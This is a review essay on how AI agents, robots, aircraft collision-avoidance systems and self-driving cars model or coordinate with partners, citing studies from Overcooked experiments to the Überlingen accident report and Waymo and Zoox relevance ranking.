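Suppose a cook's partner is slow at serving soup. The cook *encodes* this fact if someone could work it out from the cook's memory, *reports* it if the cook answers correctly when asked, and *uses* it if the cook would act differently with a faster partner. In *Position* (2024), Riemer and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models between literal theory of mind, which is predicting others, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. They found that neither implies the other. One model they trained was better at adapting to its partners than at predicting them.

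### Agents that remember how fast a partner works

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked with partners of different abilities, then looked for information about those abilities in the agents' memories. Each agent was a recurrent neural network, whose only record of the past is its hidden state, a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. The agents learned from reward alone, with no component for modelling partners and no bonus for predicting them.

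A partner could either prepare ingredients or serve soup, and its speeds at the two jobs were independent. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it had an extra action that assigned its partner's job. The agent's best response therefore depended on its partner's speeds, because a partner who prepares quickly and serves slowly should spend most of its time preparing.

In five small kitchens, this agent delivered more soups than either an agent without memory or an agent that had trained with only one partner. All three agents were tested with partners they had not met before. This agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

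Mon-Williams and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what the agents remembered. These are simple models that learn to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. The researchers trained the probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state, averaged from the start of the game up to a given step. At the first step, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the game went on and worked best on the agent that could assign jobs. They did worst, though still better than chance, on an agent that had trained with all the partners but couldn't assign jobs.

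An agent that has no control over what its partner does benefits less from knowing how fast that partner is. While setting up the experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that when they made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do so much of the work alone.

They also trained agents with partners that sometimes changed during a game. Halfway through each test game, they replaced a partner who was fast at preparing and slow at serving with one who had the opposite strengths. In all three kitchens, deliveries fell and then recovered as the agent moved its new partner to serving. The agent's hidden states came to resemble those from games played entirely with the second kind of partner.

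A final group of nearly blind agents could see only their own square, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partner prepared ingredients, and its moves ranged from perfectly reliable to completely random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

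Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge in blind agents too. Their evidence is the number of soups made, which shows that memory and varied training help but doesn't show what the memory contains. A blind agent could adapt to an unreliable partner without storing any estimate of the partner's ability, by fetching an onion itself whenever it went to collect soup and found none. These agents also couldn't assign jobs, but a partner's ability still mattered to them because it determined how much of the partner's work they should take on.

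### What a probe can't prove

If a probe can predict a partner's speed from an agent's internal state, that state contains information about the speed, but the agent may not be using it. A partner who prepares ingredients quickly fills pots quickly, so almost any record of the kitchen's recent past contains clues to the partner's speed. That could explain why the probes also worked, though less well, on the agent that had trained with a single partner and had no reason to tell partners apart. The agent that assigned jobs may also have remembered its own assignments. Since it usually gave partners their faster job, a probe could have predicted their speeds from those assignments.

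The probes also had an easier test than the agents. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each probe on 16 of the 20 games with every partner and tested it on the other four, so the test included no new partners.

Changing an agent's internal state and seeing whether its behaviour changes gives better evidence that the agent uses that state. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents interact, researchers have to rerun the rest of the game after such a change, because one altered action affects everything the others do next. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which an agent starts a game with the memory it had at the end of another. If an agent with memories of a slow server kept a fast server from serving, that would be strong evidence that it was using those memories. For now, the best evidence that their agents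 use what they know about partners is how the agents reassign jobs, especially after the switch.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have information and fail to act on it, though the task it studies involves no partner. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key in a small grid and unlock a door. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100% accuracy from its internal activity whether it had the key. Editing internal states that were easy to decode had only a limited effect on its next move, but inserting the written reasoning from a different decision redirected it strongly. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

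### Seeing what a partner is doing, or predicting it

Language models can describe their partners in words, so researchers can tell them to think about a partner and measure whether doing so helps. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* with a simulated human and a robot that share household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Separate copies of the same language model control the human and the robot, which can't send each other messages. Only the human can do certain things, such as clean objects or switch them on.

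Szlatincsán and colleagues independently varied whether agents in the same room could see what their partner was doing ("walking in the hallway", say), whether agents that met could pool what they knew about where objects were, and whether each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They ran all eight combinations with four language models on 1,000 tasks each.

The table shows the separate effects of seeing the partner and of predicting it. Wasted effort is the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to all actions.

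| Model | Wasted effort, partner's activity hidden | Wasted effort, activity visible | Success without prediction | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 82.3% | 75.2% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model but changed success rates by at most about two percentage points. Pooling knowledge about objects shortened tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek and left their success rates almost unchanged, but it lowered the smallest model's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The pooled information wasn't labelled with who had supplied it, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell which changes in the house its partner had made.

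Having to predict the partner's next action lowered success by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the other, success rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute this to *premature commitment*. An agent predicts that its partner will deal with the cup, so it moves on. If the prediction is wrong, nobody deals with the cup and the task fails. If leaving a job undone is four times as bad as doing it twice, the agent should leave a job to its partner only when it is more than 80% sure that the partner will do it.

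The predictions were much worse than that. Szlatincsán and colleagues first counted a prediction as correct if it matched either what the partner was already doing or what it did next. When they counted only the next action, accuracy fell by more than a third. The best model then predicted the right type of action about 35% of the time, whether or not it named the right object. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two models tested that way got the type wrong more than half the time.

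Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when agents had to predict, so they were mostly giving way to each other rather than duplicating work. This result and DeepSeek's pattern both fit premature commitment. DeepSeek lost 7.1 points of success when its predictions were least accurate and only 2.4 when they were most accurate. Gemini followed this pattern loosely, and the Llama models didn't follow it.

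The experiment didn't test the explanation directly, and others are possible. The instruction to predict made the prompt longer and came with a description of everything the partner could do. Each model could also write at most 250 tokens per decision, so reasoning about the partner may have left fewer tokens for planning.

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each condition only once, so any single difference of a few points is unreliable, but 15 losses in 16 comparisons would be very unlikely by chance. The result also covers only models that were told to predict. Without that instruction, the more successful models mentioned their partners more often in their reasoning. The robot did so in 9.8% of decisions with the smallest Llama model and 39.1% with DeepSeek. None of the four models was close to the frontier by October 2026, and a stronger one might predict well enough to benefit.

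### Partner models that did help

Some agents gain from an explicit partner model. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common failure in cooking games. A language model chooses a job that takes many steps, such as fetching a plate, and keeps going after its partner has started the same job.

In their agent, a separate program models the partner. It uses type-based inference on the partner's moves to estimate how likely the partner is to be doing each possible job. The language model receives these probabilities when it plans. If the partner then makes a move that contradicts a stable and confident estimate, the program interrupts the agent's current job and prompts the language model for a new plan.

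In an open kitchen, Goel and colleagues' agent identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, about the same as the 78% for ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent. But when the estimate was correct, their agent made better use of it, choosing or continuing an unsuitable job 20% of the time, compared with 41% for ProAgent.

Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the agent. These are its average scores in the open kitchen with partners who preferred plating and washing:

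| What the partner estimate does | Score |
|---|---|
| Informs the plan and triggers interruptions | 1,533 |
| Only triggers interruptions | 1,405 |
| Only informs the plan | 1,190 |
| Nothing | 1,080 |

The estimate helped more when it was used to trigger a new plan than when the language model only read it. But an agent that had the estimate in its prompt and made a new plan every ten steps scored 1,490, so most of the benefit came from replanning in time. Using the estimate as a trigger saved computation, since it led to two new plans per game instead of the 43 required by the fixed schedule.

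Scores varied a lot between games, and the method barely helped in a kitchen where neither cook could make a dish alone. In seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, at least one of two reinforcement learning agents did better.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToM2Vec* that describing a partner in words tends to commit an agent to a single guess. They instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to represent its partner as ten lists of numbers before reasoning about its own move. During training, the partner was a copy of the same model, and the agent learned to match its numbers to the internal states behind the partner's reasoning. In later games, it had to produce the numbers from its own observations.

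They compared this with other methods in three Overcooked kitchens:

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No partner model | 94.7 |
| An instruction to reason about its partner | 96.4 |
| Training to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| An estimate of its partner's theory-of-mind order, as in Mu and colleagues' work | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| The partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 |

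As the last row shows, this model scored 23.0 points higher in these kitchens when it knew what its partner was about to do. ToM2Vec produced about half of that gain, and the instruction to reason about the partner produced 1.7 points.

The instruction may have done so little because it made the agent think about its partner without giving it much new information. When asked to pick the partner's next action from six options, the ordinary model was right 55.3% of the time, the instructed model 56.3% and the ToM2Vec model 64.0%.

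The benefit carried over to partners the agent hadn't trained with. ToM2Vec added 17.3 points when the partner was GPT-5.4. But replacing the partner helped far more than modelling it. The ordinary agent averaged 96 with a copy of itself and 167 with GPT-5.4.

Part of ToM2Vec's gain could come from learning about the game, since the training partner's reasoning includes many useful thoughts about cooking. Sivakumaran and colleagues checked this by deriving the numbers from a different kitchen, or from a partner intent on sabotage. The numbers from the true situation predicted the partner's real reasoning best in 98.6% of cases, so they contain information specific to the partner's circumstances. Some of the gain could still come from learning about the game in general.

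In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), an agent also learned to predict its partner's intention when it couldn't see the whole kitchen. In a test with 66 people, teams scored higher with this agent than with either of two others, and people ranked it first most often.

These successes are compatible with the failures in the household tasks. The agents that improved had information about the partner beyond an instruction to think about it, either from a running comparison with the partner's moves or from training against the partner's actual reasoning. Mistakes also mattered less. A cook who guesses wrong in Overcooked loses a few seconds and can still deliver the next soup, whereas a household task counts as a failure if the agent forgets one cup.

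### Do language models know what their partners want?

Unlike two cooks making soup in a shared kitchen, negotiators want different things and have to find out from each other what those are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models negotiate 160 deals over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each side had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same result and only had to notice that they did.

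The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but they missed the best result on the shared issue in 76.6% of deals. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue. On average, the agreements left a fifth of the available value unclaimed.

Li and colleagues then showed a language model the finished conversations and asked what each negotiator's partner cared about most. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To see where the answers came from, they gave the conversations to a reader with its own points table and changed only that table. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those of the person it was judging and 51.6% when they were inverted, so it was partly assuming that others shared its priorities.

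Li and colleagues also asked each negotiator what its partner believed the negotiator's priorities were. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the models track the conversation much better than the negotiators' minds. But the same language model answered all the questions for both sides, and its two readings of one conversation would tend to agree anyway.

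It is also unclear how much the errors worsened the outcomes. Negotiations with more accurate partner models left 20.0% of the value unclaimed, compared with 21.3% for the others. The gap was wider on the shared issue, where the more accurate group found the best result in 26.7% of deals and the other group in 18.8%.

In other tasks too, how well a model answers questions about beliefs is a poor guide to how well it cooperates. In *EnactToM* (2026), seven language models controlled agents that had to act on what their partners knew. On the hardest tasks, the models averaged 45.0% on questions about beliefs, but none completed any of the tasks reliably over three attempts. Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on the questions and succeeded in 6.7% of its attempts. Agents can fail tasks like these for reasons unrelated to their partners, so the gap between question scores and task success doesn't measure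 partner modelling alone.

### Adjusting to partners, but badly

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models change what they do when their partners change. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the players know.

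In some games, a model played with five simple programs, and an equal share of the target was 20 units per player. When the programs always gave 0, the model could not reach the target whatever it gave. When they always gave 4, they reached the target without the model by the sixth round. In both cases, the model's best response was to give nothing.

| Model | Units given when partners always gave 0 | Units given when partners always gave 4 | Given after failure was certain | Given after success was certain |
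|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The models didn't know that their partners were programs, so it was reasonable to give something early on to see how the partners would respond. It was not reasonable to give after the outcome was certain, although some of that giving may have been due to arithmetic mistakes, since the game didn't display the running total.

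The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with programs. In all 186, the best response happened to be an equal share, which most of the models gave by default. But the paper's title goes too far about partners, because the models did change their behaviour depending on the partner, though not to a best response. In games with partners who always gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in giving for four of the five models.

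Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna largely ignored the risk of catastrophe. When asked separately, they could usually say whether contributing or holding back would earn more at a given level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Extreme caution could explain that, but not why two of the three also contributed about an equal share when the risk was zero.

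Newer and larger language models don't clearly do better at judging what a partner will understand. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on a signalling game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or she can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal.

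If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as she intends with probability q, signalling earns 20q − 10 on average. Paying earns 5 for certain, so signalling is better only if q is above three quarters. Two agents that have never agreed on a code have no reason to expect q to be that high.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" for dog to be the natural convention. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. Hayler and colleagues then told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself, which should have made coordination easier. It then paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

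Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always chose the safe option when they didn't have this information about their partner. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose it more often when they had more time to reason, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues blame the failures on both weak reasoning about the partner and not noticing that no shared convention exists. An Alice that noticed the missing convention could play well without knowing anything else about Bob.

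## How can rules and signals reduce what agents need to know?

Alice and Bob failed with the light because nobody had told them which setting meant "cat". A designer who controlled both agents could have fixed this with one line in their instructions, and neither would have had to guess how the other would read the signal. Rules and signals can also remove this guesswork for agents with different designers, as long as everyone follows them.

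A convention is the simplest rule of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people whose phone call cuts out. Each would rather the other paid to call back, but would rather pay than not talk. If both call, both hear a busy signal. A rule that the original caller calls back would solve the problem, and to follow it they only need to know who called first, which both already do. Two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment may have no such difference to base a rule on, but a designer can create one by putting up a traffic light.

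### A traffic light as a shared signal

*Correlated Equilibria* (Kesselheim, 2020) describes a game in which two drivers each choose whether to cross a junction or stop. A driver who stops loses 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash.

| Cost to driver, cost to partner | Partner crosses | Partner stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver crosses** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver stops** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In two of the three equilibria, one driver crosses and the other stops, but strangers can't tell which of them should stop. In the third, each driver crosses at random one time in 100. Both stop in 98% of meetings, and they crash once in 10,000. Each driver's average loss is 1, which is no better than always stopping.

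Now suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each gets green half the time. If both obey it, they never crash or stop needlessly, and each loses 0.5 on average. Neither would gain by disobeying alone. A driver with a green light would lose 1 by stopping instead of losing nothing by crossing, and a driver with a red light would crash.

This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a chance device that picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player their own part of it. The suggestions form an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them while the others follow them. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, players make any random choices independently, which is why the drivers without a light sometimes crash.

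The driver only needs to know how reliably others obey the signal, not where the other car is going or how its driver behaves at junctions without lights. If others stop at red with probability r, she loses 100 × (1 − r) on average by crossing on green, so she should cross only if r is above 99%. A driver facing a red light needs much less confidence in others, and should stop if there is more than a 1% chance that the driver with the green light will cross.

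Players can sometimes earn more when a signal gives each of them less information. In Aumann's version of Chicken, both players earn 6 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that player earns 2 and the other 7. If neither swerves, both earn 0. When they randomise independently in equilibrium, each earns about 4.67 on average. If a public coin toss decides who swerves, each earns 4.5 on average.

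Aumann's device instead tells both players to swerve, only the first, or only the second, with equal probability. Each player sees only their own instruction, and they average 5. A player told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so she expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from driving on, and obeys. If she learned that the other player had also been told to swerve, she would drive on to get 7 instead of 6, so the arrangement works only if the instructions stay private.

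A designer can compute a correlated equilibrium efficiently if the number of combinations of actions is manageable. Kesselheim shows that players can also approach a weaker version, called a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, without a designer if each uses a *no-regret* learning rule. Over many rounds, such a rule does almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the device and always take the same action. A player might still gain by disobeying a suggestion after hearing it, so these equilibria can be less stable than ordinary conventions.

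### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, applied the idea of traffic rules to robots. They had in mind a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer couldn't reasonably control them all, and if the robots had to negotiate with one another, they might have to do so at every step. A *social law* forbids some actions in advance, so each programmer can rely on how the other robots will behave.

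The robots move around an n by n grid, and two robots collide if they are in the same square. The most restrictive law makes every robot follow one winding route through the whole grid. No robots collide, even if they can't sense each other. But a robot may have to visit nearly every square to get back to one it has just passed, which would take almost 10,000 steps on a 100 by 100 grid.

A more flexible law also works without sensors, for any number of robots below n. Each robot repeatedly travels from the bottom right of the grid to the top left, then returns along the top and right edges. On the outward trip, it can choose any of the shortest paths that stay off the top row.

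The robots can choose these paths without consulting each other. Every step on a shortest path brings a robot one square closer to the top left corner. Two robots that set out at different times are therefore always at different distances from the corner, so they can't be in the same square. A full lap takes about 4n steps, or 400 on the 100-by-100 grid. A robot with several errands may need more than one lap, because it can't turn back.

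A third law gives robots more freedom if they can detect others one square away and are few relative to the size of the grid. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with first-come, first-served priority at junctions and fixed routes for entering and leaving the blocks between the streets. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n.

Much of that delay comes from a rule that makes robots wait inside the blocks to avoid repeated stops and starts. If restarting takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designer can drop this rule, and trips then take about 1.5 times as long as they would on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that it might therefore be more worthwhile to build robots that accelerate easily than to give them a sophisticated way to communicate.

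A law is called *useful* if it always leaves an agent a legal plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever its law-abiding partners do. A stricter law makes partners more predictable but leaves the agent fewer actions to plan with. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, though a designer has to do it only once, before the agents start work. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change.

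A useful law guarantees a plan that works, but the plan may not be a best response. A robot that knew its partners' routes might sometimes be able to skip a wait safely. Under the law, it can reach its goal without knowing those routes, but with some delay.

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys, and they leave open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws might be irrational. For example, Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws can require a robot with no errand to keep moving. Its owner pays for the energy while other people's robots benefit, so the owner has a reason to park it. A driver at a red light has no comparable reason to disobey, because she would risk crashing her own car.

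### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Robots in open spaces can't always keep to lanes. In 2011, Jur van den Berg and colleagues published *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, a method that lets robots move freely without communicating. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and sizes of those nearby. For each neighbour, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. It makes half of that change itself and assumes that the neighbour will make the other half.

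Suppose two round robots, each 1 metre wide, approach each other in a corridor, each travelling at 1 metre per second. They are 10 metres apart, and their paths are 0.4 metres apart. They will meet in five seconds, when their centres must be at least 1 metre apart. They therefore need another 0.6 metres of sideways space, so they must move apart at 0.12 metres per second. Each robot provides half of this by moving away from the other's path at 0.06 metres per second.

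If each robot made the whole correction, they would move apart at 0.24 metres per second, twice the speed needed. At the next calculation, both would detect the excess and cancel their sideways movement. That would put them back on a collision course, and the cycle would repeat. Making half the correction each avoids this without either robot knowing the other's destination.

Now suppose the second robot keeps going straight. If the first robot calculated its correction only once, it would move only 0.3 metres sideways in five seconds. That would leave 0.7 metres between their centres, and they would collide. In practice, it recalculates many times a second, each time adding half of the remaining correction. Its sideways speed rises from 0.06 to 0.09 to 0.105 metres per second and soon gets close to 0.12, so it passes safely.

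The first robot is less likely to recover if it notices the other late, can't accelerate quickly, or faces a partner that keeps turning into its path. The method's guarantee holds only if every robot follows the method. A designer can make a robot take the full correction for walls and other objects that won't react, but the robot then has to recognise those objects.

The rule also leaves a tie when two robots approach exactly head-on, because passing on either side requires an equally small correction. They need a convention, such as keeping right, or some other way to choose opposite sides of the corridor.

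### One choice between two aircraft

Aircraft settle a similar tie by radio. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates when each will come closest. At a typical cruising altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally, both choose the same direction at the same time, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address, an identification number, then reverses its choice. Neither system needs to know the other aircraft's destination or what its crew believes.

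The crews still have to follow the advice. TCAS assumes that a crew will start to respond within five seconds and will climb or descend at about 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, and one crew follows its advisory for the remaining 30 seconds. Ignoring the time it takes to reach full speed, their vertical separation depends on the other crew as follows:

| What the other crew does | Separation |
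|---|---|
| Follows its own advisory | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Moves in the same direction at the same speed | 0 feet |

At that altitude, TCAS aims for at least 600 feet of vertical separation. In this example, it could therefore cope with a crew that did nothing, but not with one that did the opposite of what it advised.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

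| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
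| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The BFU found no evidence that either TCAS unit had malfunctioned, and the two units had correctly chosen opposite directions. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either system could have separated the aircraft if both crews had relied on it. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both descended.

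Because TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, the Tupolev's crew could have inferred from their instruction to climb that the other crew had very likely been told to descend. The BFU notes that the crew did not take this into account when they decided to keep descending.

But the rules had not made the right choice clear. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. International guidance allowed pilots to use their own judgement. The Tupolev's crew had trained on TCAS, but not in a simulator, because the simulators didn't have it.

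The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. He was working alone at two workstations, and a delayed flight had taken up much of his attention. His main telephone lines and visual conflict alert were out of service during maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone. The BFU listed the lone controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS advice as the immediate causes, and included the contradictory rules and the management's tolerance of single-controller night shifts among the systemic causes.

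Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This would give pilots less discretion, but the BFU argued that they have no better basis for a decision in those few seconds than TCAS.

### Checking that others comply

A rule can replace many partner models with the single assumption that partners will obey it, but testing that assumption can take many observations. In Kesselheim's game, a driver with a green light should cross only if more than 99% of others stop at red. If she knew nothing about local drivers, she would need to see about 300 in a row stop to be 95% confident of that. Even then, the next driver might be an exception. She can get evidence about that driver by checking whether the approaching car is slowing down.

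TCAS makes a similar check. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice during an encounter, for example telling a climbing crew to descend. But the reversal logic had a weakness when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending, and only one crew was following the advice. According to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre at MIT, European observations of such weaknesses led to a proposed change in 2004.

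The revised version, 7.1, detects this kind of vertical chase and can reverse the advice to the crew that is complying. To do this, it needs data on how the other aircraft is moving, but not the reason its crew is disobeying. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* tested it on more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded flights, partly to see how it performed when one pilot ignored the advisory.

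The BFU also recommended sending TCAS advisories automatically to controllers. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the radio frequency. With an automatic message, the controller could have learned sooner that his instruction conflicted with TCAS.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, builds more of this uncertainty into its design. Its developers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. With it, they calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in tables. Aircraft still coordinate by exchanging messages about which of them will pass above. A pilot can follow the advice without modelling the other crew, but the developers had to consider how crews behave, including crews that respond late.

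## What must a self-driving car know about other road users?

An aircraft with TCAS usually has one other aircraft to avoid, and the two exchange messages. A self-driving car in a city may have dozens of people and vehicles around it, and most signal nothing beyond what their movements and indicators show. The car also has to revise its path several times a second, so it can't study them all closely. Which facts about them matter depends on the decision it is making.

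| What the car might know | Example | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions and right of way | At a four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first | Which lane to enter, and whose turn it is |
| Who could affect its path | A cyclist ahead matters, but one who has already passed does not | Where to spend computing time |
| Intention | An oncoming car is about to turn across its lane | Whether to go now or wait |
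| Reaction | The driver behind will slow down if the car starts to merge | Whether to move before there is a gap |
| Fine motion | The vehicle in front is braking hard | How hard to brake in the next second |

The first row describes a policy that nearly everyone in a place shares, so engineers can build it into the car's map and rules. The car can directly measure what the last row describes. The things in the middle rows vary between drivers and from moment to moment, and most of the research is about them. None of them requires the car to know what another driver ultimately wants. For example, before pulling out, the car needs to know whether an oncoming car will turn, though a sign that the other driver is heading for the petrol station would help it guess.

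### Picking out who matters

Most road users near a car don't affect how it drives. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people watch 20-second recordings from Waymo's cars and mark every road user who influenced the car's driving. Five people labelled each recording, and a road user counted if any of them marked it. Even by this generous standard, only 13% of road users counted on average. Those who counted were an average of 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were the most likely to count, perhaps because they share the road with cars, whereas many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

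Waymo had already worked on automating the choice of which road users' behavior to predict. Its engineers ran the planner, the program that chooses the car's path, on recorded drives and logged which road users caused it to act. They then trained a model to produce the same ranking quickly enough for a moving car. The patent application *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ding, Refaat and Ross, 2020) describes running a prediction model only on highly ranked road users.

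Testing a road user's relevance by deleting it from the scene and seeing whether the car's plan changes can miss road users that matter. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, deleting either of them leaves the plan unchanged, because the other is still in the way. Roelofs and colleagues give this example to explain why they preferred human judgement. A changed plan is also not necessarily worse, as Bosio, Woelki and colleagues (2025) point out in *RDAR*.

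Bosio and colleagues, working with Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, instead measured how well the car drove. They kept a trained driving policy fixed while a second network chose a few road users for it to see and hid the rest. The second network earned a high reward when the car drove well, so it learned which road users the car could safely ignore. This test resembles the one that let Pynadath and Marsella's simulated bully merge his models of the teacher.

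They tested the result on 12,000 ten-second scenarios from Las Vegas, Seattle, San Francisco and a campus near Stanford.

| Road users the policy could see | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|
| All | 0.68% |
| The 10 that RDAR chose | 0.77% |
| The 10 nearest | 1.34% |
| 10 chosen at random | 12.5% |

The driving policy had about 11 more collisions when it was shown only the ten road users RDAR selected than when it was shown all of them, and about 79 more when it was shown only the nearest ten. Distance is therefore a useful guide, but choosing by distance alone leaves out some road users who matter, such as a driver approaching fast from further away.

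The car still has to track the others. At every step, the best version of RDAR reads everyone's position and movement before ranking them. The car avoids the more computationally demanding work of reasoning about how each of the others might interact with it and with one another.

To make the ranking faster, *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a model that estimates relevance within milliseconds on a single processor. It leaves for future work how objects affect one another's relevance, which is the difficulty with the two pedestrians.

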